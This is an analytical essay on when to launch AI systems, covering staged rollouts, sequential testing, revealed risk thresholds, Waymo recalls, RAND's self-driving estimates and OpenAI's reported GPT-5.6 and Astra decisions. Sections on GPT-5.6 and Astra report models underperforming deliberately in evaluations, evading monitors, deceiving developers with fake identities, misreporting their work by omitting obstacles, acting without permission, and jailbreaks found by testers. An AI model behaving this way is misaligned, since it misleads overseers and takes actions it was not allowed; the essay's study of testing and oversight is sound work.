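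Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied the same idea to business investment in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. In one of their examples, a factory costs $1,600 to build and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $200 now, and next year the price will move permanently to $300 or $100, with equal probability. At an interest rate of 10%, building now is worth $600 on average, while waiting a year and building only if the price rises is worth $773 in today's money. The firm should therefore wait, even though building now would be profitable and waiting means giving up the first year's sale.

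The extra value of waiting depends on how hard the launch is to undo. If important evidence is due in three months, a company with a hosted service can often launch now and withdraw the system if the evidence is unfavorable. A company that publishes weights can't withdraw them, so it should either wait or require a lower probability of harm before launching. Waiting also does irreversible harm, because the company can't later help the people who needed the system during the delay.

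*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a model of how firms adopt AI, treats waiting and piloting as opposite responses to uncertainty. A firm that waits can see how the technology develops, but it learns nothing about how the technology would work in its own organisation. A pilot provides that knowledge but costs money. The paper repeats Adner and Levinthal's earlier warning that a sequence of decisions counts as a real option only if the possible loss is bounded and a meaningful decision remains. A staged launch fails the second condition if the company has already promised a date for the full launch and would keep to it regardless.

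### What a staged launch can reveal

The payoffs for the invented company's staged launch leave out anything it learns. To include that, suppose the company stages the launch for half the period that the payoffs cover and then widens it unless it has found a flaw. A sound agent earns half of 8 and half of 20, or 14. A flaw costs 15 if it comes to light in the first stage and 200 if it doesn't. If d is the chance that the first stage reveals a flaw, and there are no false alarms, the plan is worth

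0.95 × 14 − 0.05 × [15d + 200(1 − d)] = 3.3 + 9.25d

With d at 80%, that is 10.7, which beats the 9 from launching fully at once. This holds only if d is above about 62%. If d is below 38%, the company would do better never to widen the launch, since a permanent staged launch is worth 6.85. A first stage that reveals nothing mostly delays the benefits and then exposes everyone to the flaw.

d is high only if the flaw can occur in the small group and somebody is measuring the right thing. For example, a flaw in handling year-end accounts won't appear in a trial that runs in June, and a group of vetted customers is unlikely to include a criminal who would misuse the system.

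Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had a flaw that crash counts could easily have missed. From the start of the 2025–26 school year, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported Waymo cars illegally passing school buses that had stopped for children, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The incident it describes in detail involved no crash. The evidence included video, and the bus had cameras that photograph drivers who fail to stop.

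*Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that Texas authorities asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, and that Waymo refused because it believed its recent software fixes were sufficient. On 10 December 2025, Waymo notified regulators of a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, but the district reported further incidents on 12 and 14 January. On the 12th, the car stopped for the bus and prompted a remote human assistant to check whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Monitoring of a staged launch should therefore include the people who support the system, since a software fix may not prevent their mistakes.

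### Designing the stages

Software companies have long released new versions in steps. *Safely and Quickly Deploying New Features with a Staged Rollout Framework* (2019) describes releasing software to a larger share of users at each stage while continuously monitoring how well it works. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) explains canary tests, in which a company randomly assigns users to the new or old version and blocks the new one if it performs significantly worse. Random assignment matters because early volunteers tend to differ from other users.

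**Group size.** A company can also use 3/n, the limit on the failure rate after a clean run, to work out how large a group it needs. To have a 95% chance of seeing a type of failure at least once when it occurs at rate f, the company has to observe about 3/f tasks. The hypothetical company's 2,000 early customers give the agent 100,000 tasks a day.

| Failure rate | Tasks needed | Time if monitoring catches every failure | Time if it catches one in ten |
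|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 7 hours | 3 days |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 3 days | 1 month |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 months | 8 years |

Better monitoring shortens the stage as much as a larger group would, without exposing more people to the flaw. No stage of a reasonable length will reliably detect the rarest failures in the table.

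These figures assume that a failure is equally likely with every customer. If the flaw appears only with an old database program that two of the 20,000 customers use, a random group of 2,000 has an 81% chance of including neither. More tasks from the same group would not help. The company would do better to pick some customers deliberately so that the group includes the unusual set-ups.

To tell whether a common failure has become more frequent, the company must compare the new version with the old one, which takes more data. Suppose the old agent annoys users in 1% of tasks. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 1.5%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the company needs about 6,100 tasks with each version. It needs ten times as many to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.15%.

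The company should decide before the launch what result would make it stop, because a team that has watched customers enjoy the product will find reasons to continue. It also has to allow for how often it checks the data. An ordinary statistical test with a 5% false alarm rate for a single check has about a 19% chance of at least one false alarm if the company applies it ten times as the data accumulate. Checking less often would leave users exposed to a faulty release for longer, so *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (2022) recommends tests designed for continuous checking.

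A simple version works as follows. Suppose the company can live with a minor failure in 1 task in 10,000 but not in 3 in 10,000. After k failures in n tasks, the higher rate explains the data better than the lower one by a factor of about

3^k × e^(−n/5,000)

If the company stops the agent when this ratio reaches 20, it has at most a 5% chance of stopping one whose true failure rate is acceptable, however often it checks. It would stop the agent at 5 failures in the first 10,000 tasks, 12 in the first 50,000 or 21 in the first 100,000. An agent with the higher rate would average 15 failures in 50,000 tasks, so the company would usually catch it within a day. One confirmed case of a severe failure, such as deleting a customer's records, should be enough to stop the agent.

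Launching to a small group first limits harm mainly after the company has detected a flaw. If a flaw occurs once in 100,000 tasks, the company needs 300,000 tasks to be fairly sure of seeing it. The flaw will occur three times on average in those tasks, whether they come from 2,000 customers over three days or from 20,000 customers over seven hours. If the company then takes two days to confirm the cause and withdraw the agent, the flaw will occur on average another 2 times in a staged launch and another 20 times in a full one.

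If the company could react within two hours, a full launch would cause about 4 failures, fewer than the 5 in a staged launch with the slow reaction. It should therefore rehearse the rollback before it decides on the size of the group. But some harms take a long time to discover. If customers take two months to discover that data was stolen, those months count as reaction time, and launching to a small group is much safer.

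A developer can roll back part of a launch without withdrawing the whole system. In May 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 robotaxis that might drive onto flooded roads, according to Reuters (2026). While it developed a full remedy, it tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo owns all the cars and that every affected one had received the interim fix. A developer that hosts its own AI system has similar control and can switch off one tool or suspend access for one group of users.

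### GPT-5.6 and the US government

In June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* that the request came out of talks with two White House offices, one responsible for cybersecurity and the other for science and technology. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government would approve access customer by customer. Earlier that month, according to Fortune (2026), President Trump had ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for companies to give the government access to new models up to 30 days before a wider release.

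The preview began on 26 June with about 20 approved companies. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). After more testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

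People disagree about whether the government gave OpenAI permission to release GPT-5.6. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 after US government approval* (Stan, 2026) described the model as the first from a leading US developer to be cleared through a government access process. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that a White House official insisted that no permission was required or granted and that companies decide when to release their models.

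OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from people who need them, including network defenders, and should not become the norm. But in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it also gave its own reason for a phased release, acknowledging that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use a model or combine it with other tools. It wanted to learn from the preview whether the safeguards would let legitimate users finish normal work. The twenty companies in the preview could answer that fairly well, but they could reveal very little about misuse because they were all trusted partners that the government had approved.

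The evidence about misuse came from people paid to attack the safeguards. Four private firms began testing on 3 June, and OpenAI fixed everything they found before launch. OpenAI's own automated search found an attack that got past all the safeguards on 10% of a set of hacking tasks. After further fixes, the attack worked on none of them. But the UK's AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks in every round of its testing, often within hours. These are ways of defeating the safeguards that work on many different requests. OpenAI worked to block the specific jailbreaks the Institute found, but the Institute expected further testing to find more like them.

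By July, then, another round of attacks would probably have produced another jailbreak. That would have helped repair the safeguards, but everyone already expected it, so it was unlikely to change the launch decision. The public launch came 13 days after the preview began, a short delay for a model meant to be in use for months. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends mostly on whether any result from the government's tests could have led OpenAI to hold the model back. OpenAI said the government supported a wider launch if no concerns arose during the testing period, which suggests that a bad enough result might have stopped it.

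### A test that changed GPT-6.2 Astra

An outside test of GPT-6.2 Astra led to a change before launch. SecureBio, an organisation that assesses biological risks from AI, received access on 26 October 2026 and reported its first findings four days later. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and uses separate classifiers to block dangerous exchanges. SecureBio tested a version with the biological classifiers switched off to see how the model would behave without them.

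That version refused only about 2% of one set of hazardous biology requests. Earlier models that SecureBio had tested in the same way had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version, which refused every request in the set. SecureBio delivered its final report on 13 November, and OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

The versions with full safeguards had blocked these requests throughout, so launching without the fix might have done no harm. But users sometimes find ways around classifiers, and OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers, so the model's own refusals are a valuable backup. SecureBio's assessment took 18 days, which seems a short time for what it found. It was useful because SecureBio could test the model's refusals without the classifiers, which ordinary users can't do, and because it reported early enough for OpenAI to change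 the model. A staged launch with the classifiers on would probably not have revealed the problem.

The updated version passed the same set of requests that had exposed the weakness, but a developer can fix a model's answers to a known test without fixing the underlying fault. Passing a new set of requests would be stronger evidence.

### When waiting costs lives

The best-known estimate of the harm from waiting concerns self-driving cars. Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the RAND Corporation, modelled 500 possible futures to compare introducing the cars early and late. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of those futures.

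| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Years until they cover 80% of US miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early scenario, the cars improve as they drive more miles and are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 futures and in the short run in most of them. According to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, the full report reached the same conclusion when it compared cars that were 10% safer at introduction with cars that were 75% safer.

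These results are a good reason to take wrong holds seriously, but they offer little guidance on how to launch under uncertainty. The comparison assumes that the cars are already safer than human drivers at launch, so an early launch is never a wrong launch. A regulator in 2020 would have had to establish that first, and RAND noted that there was no accepted method for doing so. If the cars had turned out to be 10% more dangerous than human drivers, early mass adoption would have caused more deaths until the cars improved or somebody withdrew them.

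Kalra also warned that a backlash after a crash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life of all, and suggested that the right time to launch was probably between just better than average and nearly perfect. RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband was then president of a company developing autonomous vehicles, and said that neither he nor the companies he had worked for had influenced the report.

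Waymo took a middle course by opening a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and then expanding a city at a time, to San Francisco in 2022, Los Angeles in 2023 and, on a limited scale, Austin in 2024. By mid-2025 its cars had driven nearly 100 million miles without a human driver and had 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than people driving on the same roads, according to an analysis by the neurosurgeon Jonathan Slotkin described in eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* (2025). By June 2026 the total was 271.3 million miles, and Waymo put the reduction at 95%, or about 3 such crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. Crashes causing any injury were down 82%.

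Waymo publishes these figures about itself, but independent researchers have also found a large improvement. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS). It counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, and found 68% fewer than for human drivers in the same areas and years. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that the rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small.

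Waymo's cars in 2026 are close to the level of safety projected for 2035 in RAND's early scenario. This supports the claim that waiting for near-perfection in 2020 would have been harmful. But the cars have not saved nearly as many lives as in that scenario, because there are so few of them. During the IIHS study period, people in the same areas drove about 4,400 miles for every driverless mile. There is also too little data yet to draw firm conclusions about deaths. A little over one death occurs per 100 million miles on American roads, so ordinary drivers would have been involved in only about three fatal crashes over the total distance Waymo's cars have driven. The cars also keep to urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) noted, so their record may not carry over to other roads.

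A faster expansion would also have made failures harder to track. Teoh and colleagues had to read and classify the crash reports by hand to compare the cars with human drivers, and they consider this method unsustainable as fleets grow. Companies have to report crashes but not their mileage. Waymo discloses its mileage voluntarily, but its competitors don't, so outsiders can't calculate the competitors' crash rates per mile.

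## Inferring risk tolerance from past decisions

The cost ratio of 10 in the invented company's payoff table comes from estimates of what each outcome would gain or lose. The company's past decisions provide a second estimate. Each time the company launched or held an earlier system, it accepted or refused some probability of a serious flaw. The probability above which it held systems is its revealed threshold, and the threshold formula converts that into a cost ratio. If the two ratios differ, the table may leave out something the company cares about, or the company may not have acted on its stated values.

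### Finding the threshold

The company first lists its past launches and holds, including systems that a team dropped before anyone called a meeting, because launches alone don't show what level of risk it won't accept. It then uses dated test reports, forecasts and minutes to work out what people believed p and the stakes were at the time of each decision.

Memory is a poor substitute for these documents. In a 1975 study, Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to recall the probabilities they had given to various events before President Nixon's trips to Beijing and Moscow. When people thought an event had happened, they tended to remember giving it a higher probability than they actually had. Executives who look back on a bad launch will probably also remember more doubt than they felt.

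The last step is to find the threshold that best separates the launches from the holds. Suppose the company has already decided whether to launch seven earlier agents, all with the same stakes as the new one, and its only options each time were to launch fully or hold.

| Estimated p | 1% | 2% | 4% | 6% | 7% | 12% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | Launch | Launch | Launch | Hold | Launch | Hold | Hold |

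No threshold fits every decision, because the company held at 6% and launched at 7%. One reasonable method is to add up how far the misfits lie on the wrong side of each possible threshold. With a threshold of 5%, the only misfit is the launch at 7%, which is 2 points away. With a threshold of 8%, the only misfit is the hold at 6%, also 2 points away. Anywhere between 6% and 7% there are two misfits, but their distances add up to only 1 point, the smallest total possible. The midpoint of that range is 6.5%, which gives a cost ratio of

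(1 − 0.065) / 0.065 = 14.4

The company has therefore acted as if a wrong launch were about 14 times as bad as a wrong hold, compared with 10 times in its payoff table. Its executives may worry about reputational damage that the table omits. A logistic regression, which assumes that a hold becomes steadily more likely as p rises, gives a similar threshold of about 6.9%.

Seven decisions are too few to show that the company is more cautious than its table implies. By the usual 95% standard, the regression is consistent with thresholds as far apart as 3% and 15%, which correspond to cost ratios of 32 and just under 6. The result also depends heavily on two decisions. Without the launch at 7%, any threshold between 4% and 6% would fit perfectly, and the ratio would be between 16 and 24. Without the hold at 6%, any threshold between 7% and 12% would fit perfectly, and the ratio would be between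 7 and 13, a range that includes the table's 10. The company should reread its files on those two agents before doing further calculations.

The files may show, for instance, that the agent launched at 7% could have done only $100 million of damage. To compare decisions with different stakes, the company can divide the expected loss from each launch by the expected gain:

(p × H) / ((1 − p) × B)

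A company that follows the expected-value rule launches when the ratio of expected loss to expected gain is below 1. Given its smaller stakes, the launch at 7% has a ratio of 0.38. The ratio is 0.42 for the launch at 4% and 0.64 for the hold at 6%, so every launch has a lower ratio than every hold. The company seems to have required an expected loss of no more than about half the expected gain.

The inference also depends on which options the company had. If its "holds" were actually staged launches, it was choosing between a staged launch and a full one. For that choice, the payoff table gives a cost ratio of 185/12, or about 15, and a threshold of 6.1%. A revealed threshold of 6.5% would then be close to the table's.

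### If the estimates were wrong

The method's main weakness is that it takes the company's estimates of p as given. If the true probabilities were double the estimates, the company actually launched at 2%, 4%, 8% and 14% and held at 12%, 24% and 40%. The same seven decisions then give a threshold of 13% and a cost ratio of 6.7.

The company thought it was accepting at most a 6.5% chance of a serious flaw, which is evidence about its values. A regulator would care more that customers were actually exposed to launches with up to a 14% chance of one.

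How the four launched agents turned out is weak evidence of which set of probabilities is right. The chance that all four were sound is 87% if the estimates were accurate and 74% if the true probabilities were twice as high. The company therefore has to check its estimates against something that happens more often than serious flaws. OpenAI did this when it compared its forecasts for GPT-5.4 with real traffic, and found a median error of a factor of 1.5. An error of that size in p would put the invented company's threshold anywhere from 4.3% to 9.8%, and its cost ratio anywhere from 22 to 9.

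Estimates can also drift towards the answer people want. Once a team knows that management stops launches at about 6.5%, an analyst who believes the risk is 8% may feel some pressure to write 6%. A record with many estimates just below the threshold and hardly any just above it gives an auditor reason to suspect this.

### Risk tolerance in money

So far the method has assumed that a loss of $200 million is exactly ten times as bad as a loss of $20 million. Many companies would disagree, because the larger loss might threaten their survival. Economists represent this attitude with a utility function, which converts money into a measure of how much it matters to the decision-maker. A common choice is exponential utility:

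U(x) = 1 − e^(−x/R)

Here x is the payoff and R is the risk tolerance, an amount of money. For example, a company with a risk tolerance of $100 million would be roughly indifferent between accepting and refusing an even chance of gaining $100 million or losing $50 million. The larger R is, the closer the company comes to choosing by expected value.

An option's certainty equivalent is the sure payment that the company would value as highly as the option. If an option gains G when the agent is sound and loses L when it is flawed, its certainty equivalent is

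−R × ln[(1 − p) × e^(−G/R) + p × e^(L/R)]

The table applies this to the payoff table with p at 5%. All figures are in millions of dollars.

| Risk tolerance R | Full launch | Staged launch | Choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| 100 | −13.7 | 6.7 | Staged launch |
| 300 | 4.2 | 6.8 | Staged launch |
| 590 | 6.8 | 6.8 | About equal |
| 1,000 | 7.8 | 6.8 | Full launch |
| Unlimited (expected value) | 9.0 | 6.85 | Full launch |

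A company that chooses the full launch over the staged one at p = 5% reveals a risk tolerance, R, above about $590 million. If it chooses the staged launch, R is below that. A single choice gives only a bound, and the bound depends heavily on p. At p = 2%, choosing the full launch shows only that R is above about $116 million. Above p = 6.1%, no risk tolerance can explain a full launch, because the staged launch has both the higher average payoff and the smaller possible loss.

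No single risk tolerance R fits all seven of the company's earlier decisions, just as no single threshold does. The hold at 6% implies an R below about $260 million, and the launch at 7% implies an R above about $400 million.

Those decisions also cannot show why the company was cautious. A company with a threshold of 6.5% might be risk-neutral and consider a wrong launch 14 times as bad as a wrong hold, or it might equally accept the table's ratio of 10 and have a risk tolerance of about $320 million. Decisions about smaller products would help distinguish these explanations, because risk aversion makes little difference when the stakes are low. For an agent with a tenth of the gains and losses, the risk-neutral company would keep its threshold at 6.5%, while the risk-averse company would raise its threshold to 8.8%.

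Ronald Howard's *Decision Analysis: Practice and Promise* (1988) gives three rules of thumb for R, based on companies he had advised: about 6.4% of sales, 1.24 times net income or 15.7% of equity. By these rules, a company with a risk tolerance of $590 million would have about $9.2 billion in sales, $480 million in net income or $3.8 billion in equity. The rules can easily give different values for an AI developer, which may have large sales and no profit.

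A bigger problem with using such rules for a launch is that they describe how much of its own money a company will risk, while the payoffs in the invented company's table cover everyone affected. A company with a large balance sheet can absorb a larger loss, but that doesn't make the customers whose records the agent deletes any more willing to accept the risk.

### What oil companies' drilling decisions reveal

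Oil companies provide better data for this method than AI developers do. They choose among many prospects, their geologists record their estimates of the chance of finding oil, and a company can take a share of a well instead of all of it. An analyst can infer more about a company's risk tolerance from the size of its share than from a yes-or-no decision.

Suppose a dry well loses C, a successful one gains G, and the chance of success is s. A company with exponential utility should take the share

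W = R / (G + C) × ln[(s × G) / ((1 − s) × C)]

and an observer who knows the share can solve this for R. Say that a well would lose $10 million if dry and gain $50 million if successful, with a 25% chance of success. A company that takes 40% of it reveals a risk tolerance of about $47 million. Taking the whole well would require at least $117 million. If the company's geologists really put the chance of success at 20%, however, the same 40% share implies about $108 million, more than twice as much. The method is therefore as sensitive to probabilities here as it is for launches.

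Michael Walls and James Dyer took this approach in *Risk Propensity and Firm Performance* (1996), a study of large petroleum companies' exploration decisions in the 1980s. They inferred each company's risk tolerance from how it had spread its exploration budget over risky ventures. Larger companies can afford larger losses, so Walls and Dyer divided each company's risk tolerance by the value they would expect for a company of its size. A ratio above 1 means that the company took more risk than its size alone would explain. They found that this ratio was related to how well the companies performed.

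That result doesn't show that a bolder or more timid policy would have paid off. A large discovery may itself make a company bolder, and luck strongly affects who finds oil in a single decade. Adjusting for company size would still be useful for AI. A start-up and a giant that both stage a launch at p = 5% may have quite different attitudes to risk, because the same loss would bankrupt the start-up and barely affect the giant.

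Choosing how many customers to include in a staged launch is like an oil company choosing what share of a well to take, so we could infer a developer's risk tolerance, R, from that choice in the same way. The formula needs some adjustment because halving a company's share of a well halves both the gain and the loss, whereas a staged launch with close monitoring usually cuts the loss by more than the gain.

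### How many decisions it takes

Inverse decision theory is the study of how to infer a decision-maker's values from choices between two actions. In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) worked out when this is possible and how many choices an observer needs to see.

The costs of all four combinations of choice and outcome reduce to a single threshold for p, which is 9.1% for the invented company. An observer who sees only the choices can therefore infer the trade-off between the costs, but not each cost separately.

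Easy decisions reveal almost nothing about that trade-off. Laidlaw and Russell use the example of an emergency doctor who treats possible heart attacks. If every patient either obviously has one or obviously doesn't, a cautious doctor and a bold one will treat the same people. Their values affect whom they treat only in doubtful cases. Similarly, the company's launch at 1% and its hold at 20% would fit nearly any plausible cost ratio, so most of the information comes from the decisions at 4%, 6% and 7%.

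To estimate the threshold to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, it is enough to observe

ln(2/δ) / (D × ε)

decisions, where D measures how densely the probabilities cluster around the threshold. If the values of p in a company's past decisions were spread evenly from 0 to 20%, D would be 1/0.2, or 5. An observer who wants to be 95% sure of placing the threshold within 1 percentage point would need 74 decisions. A company that makes five such decisions a year would take almost 15 years to supply them, and its values would probably have changed by then. Fifteen decisions would be enough for a margin of 5 points, but a threshold of "6.5%, give or take 5 points" corresponds to any cost ratio from about 8 to 66. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no method can improve on their formula in general by more than a constant factor.

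The formula assumes that the decision-maker always follows the threshold. People often don't, but the observer can still recover the threshold if the departures have a suitable structure. For example, a doctor might look only at blood pressure and heart rate but make the best decision possible from them. The observer then has to work out how likely a heart attack would have seemed from those two readings alone. If a developer ignores its testers' impressions, as OpenAI largely did with the GPT-4o update, the relevant p is the one that the remaining evidence supported. If the observer doesn't know which evidence the decision-maker ignored, the number of decisions required can grow with the square of the precision, so that halving the margin of error takes four times as many. If the observer knows only that the decisions were close to optimal, even unlimited data won't determine the threshold.

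The same approach can show whether a decision-maker applies one standard to everyone. Laidlaw and Russell suggest estimating separate thresholds for different groups, for example to see whether a doctor treats insured and uninsured patients differently. A developer could compare the risk it accepts for internal use with the risk it accepts for public launches, or the risk it accepts from flaws that mainly hurt its customers with the risk from flaws that mainly hurt bystanders. Finding a lower cost ratio for harm to bystanders would be uncomfortable but useful.

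All of these results assume that the decision-maker chooses by expected utility and that the observer knows the true probabilities, which Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge is rare in practice. The results establish how many decisions are enough when the estimates of p are right, but that guarantee does not hold if every estimate is half the true value.

### Launch criteria from online experiments

Companies that run online experiments have much longer records, often with thousands of small launches and a measured effect for each. Research on these records mostly has purposes other than inferring risk tolerance. *Choosing a Proxy Metric from Past Experiments* (Tripuraneni and colleagues, 2023), for example, used a large collection of experiments on a recommendation system to find short-term measures that predict a more important long-term outcome. Such measures help a company predict an outcome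 it wants, but they don't show how much harm it has been willing to accept in return.

A company could estimate how it has traded one measure for another by fitting a logistic regression of its past launch decisions on several measures at once. The ratio of two coefficients gives the rate of the trade. Suppose each 1% gain in use raises the log-odds of a launch by 0.8, and each extra complaint per thousand users lowers them by 2.4. Then the company has been willing to give up a 3% gain in use to avoid one more complaint per thousand users. This rate may surprise the company, since probably nobody chose it.

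The method handles serious flaws poorly. Small product changes rarely risk disaster, so a model of those decisions would have to extrapolate a long way to apply to an agent that might delete customers' records. It also can't assign weight to a harm that nobody measured. A regression on OpenAI's launches before the GPT-4o update, for instance, would have had no sycophancy score to include.

### Starr and the safety of past technologies

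The idea of inferring acceptable risk from past behaviour predates all of this work, and an early version applied it to society as a whole. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the nuclear engineer Chauncey Starr asked how much risk the public would accept from a new technology. Starr assumed that society had found a roughly acceptable balance between the risks and benefits of older technologies by trial and error, so figures on deaths and spending would show that balance.

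Starr estimated the risk of death per hour of exposure and the monetary benefit per person for activities such as flying, hunting, driving and using electric power. People seemed to accept risks about 1,000 times as great from voluntary activities as from involuntary ones that offered the same benefit. The accepted risk rose with roughly the third power of the benefit, so people would accept about eight times the risk for twice the benefit. Starr also suggested that people judge other risks against the risk of death from disease.

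Harry Otway and Jerry Cohen reanalysed Starr's data in 1975 and found that the results depended heavily on the assumptions and on how one handled the data. But the more serious challenge was to the assumption that people find existing risks acceptable.

Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues tested that assumption in *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978) by asking people directly. They had 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, judge 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns and skiing. The participants rated the risks and benefits, then said how much safer each activity would have to be for its risk to be acceptable, or how much riskier it could become and still be acceptable.

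Participants generally considered current risks too high. They also saw little systematic relationship between the activities' current risks and their benefits, which fits poorly with the view that society had already traded one against the other. When Fischhoff and colleagues instead compared benefits with the level of risk participants would accept, they found that participants would accept more risk from more beneficial activities. How much risk people would accept for a given benefit also depended on qualities such as how familiar and controllable the risk was.

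The sample was small and unrepresentative, and questionnaire answers may not reflect what people would give up to be safer. Even so, the study shows why people don't necessarily accept the risks they live with. They may not know about a risk or have a safer alternative.

A company's past launches are ambiguous in the same way. The invented company may have launched at 7% because a rival was about to release a similar agent, or because the executive who objected was on holiday. The company knows more about its reasons than Starr could know about society's, but this helps only if somebody wrote them down. Measuring the company's revealed tolerance well doesn't settle whether the company should follow it, which is part of choosing a rule for the next launch.

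### OpenAI's three decisions on Astra

OpenAI made three public decisions about closely related models in less than three months. It released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra on 28 September and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The two launches and the cancellation between them seem to offer an unusually good opportunity to estimate the company's risk threshold.

| Model | Decision | Reported strengths | Reported problems |
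|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Released | About half as many serious misalignment flags as GPT-5.6 Sol; harder to jailbreak | Critical hacking ability; harder to monitor than Sol |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Cancelled | Better at writing and at finishing hard tasks alone | Less honest about what it had done; more likely to act without permission |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Released | Better at professional tasks at a much lower cost | More likely to omit known obstacles from its reports; better at evading monitors in some tests |

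OpenAI published far more about GPT-6 Astra than about the cancelled model. At launch, OpenAI cited Astra's perfect record on the test based on the Hugging Face incident. But it also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol and could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected when testers pushed it to evade the monitors.

Outside tests were less favourable. On the day of the cancellation, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than earlier OpenAI models. Astra had created fake identities to deceive developers, according to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026). The Institute's Robert Kirk noted that Astra attacked even targets it had described as real. So whether even GPT-6 Astra improved on its predecessor depends on which tests are used.

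OpenAI gave reasons for scrapping the release of GPT-6.1 Astra but didn't say how often the problems occurred. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had regressed in two areas. She said it wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, and that it continued tasks without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) notes that the original report didn't identify the two evaluations.

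GPT-6.2 Astra had a problem that sounds similar to the first of these. Mowshowitz, summarising OpenAI's system card, reports that it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work, though it performed about as well on most alignment tests. OpenAI also found that the model was less resistant to jailbreaks, and responded by making it more conservative about high-risk requests. It was the first model OpenAI released that met the High threshold for AI self-improvement, the company's category for models that could speed up AI research. In its favour, it scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026).

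At least three rules could have produced these decisions. The closest to OpenAI's own language is an absolute bar. Jain said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar", which suggests a fixed standard that the other two models met. This is consistent with everything OpenAI has published, but only because OpenAI hasn't published the bar. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that it changed between September and November.

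Jain's remark about regressions suggests a different rule, under which a model must be at least as safe as its predecessor. This rule doesn't fit past decisions if it applies to every measure. GPT-6.2 Astra was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles, and GPT-6 Astra was worse than Sol on monitorability. The rule would also be hard to satisfy across many tests. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra for jailbreaks, hallucinations, deception, obedience to restrictions and much else. If a developer runs 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of showing a decline by luck, an equally safe model has a 64% chance of failing at least one.

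A looser version does fit. OpenAI may tolerate small regressions and block large ones, or it may care most about models that exceed their authority. GPT-6.1 Astra got worse in that respect, while GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on tests of agents' work. To check the first possibility, people outside the company would need to know how large each regression was.

OpenAI may also have weighed several measures against one another. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. On this account, the cancelled model's two failings together outweighed its usefulness, while the lower cost and stronger safeguards of GPT-6.2 Astra made up for its less complete reports. A weighing rule can fit almost any sequence of decisions,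 so its fit with these three is only weak evidence for it.

The stakes also differed each time, which could explain the decisions even if OpenAI's risk tolerance never changed. Jackson reports that OpenAI planned to keep using the base model behind GPT-6.1 Astra for later versions, so cancelling the launch only delayed many of the benefits. Customers had a successor between two and seven weeks after GPT-6.1 Astra would have appeared. Suppose the invented company also expects a replacement soon, so that a wrong hold loses only $5 million instead of $20 million. The cost ratio rises from 10 to 40, and the threshold falls from 9.1% to 2.4%. A company with an unchanged risk tolerance could then cancel one model and later release another with the same p.

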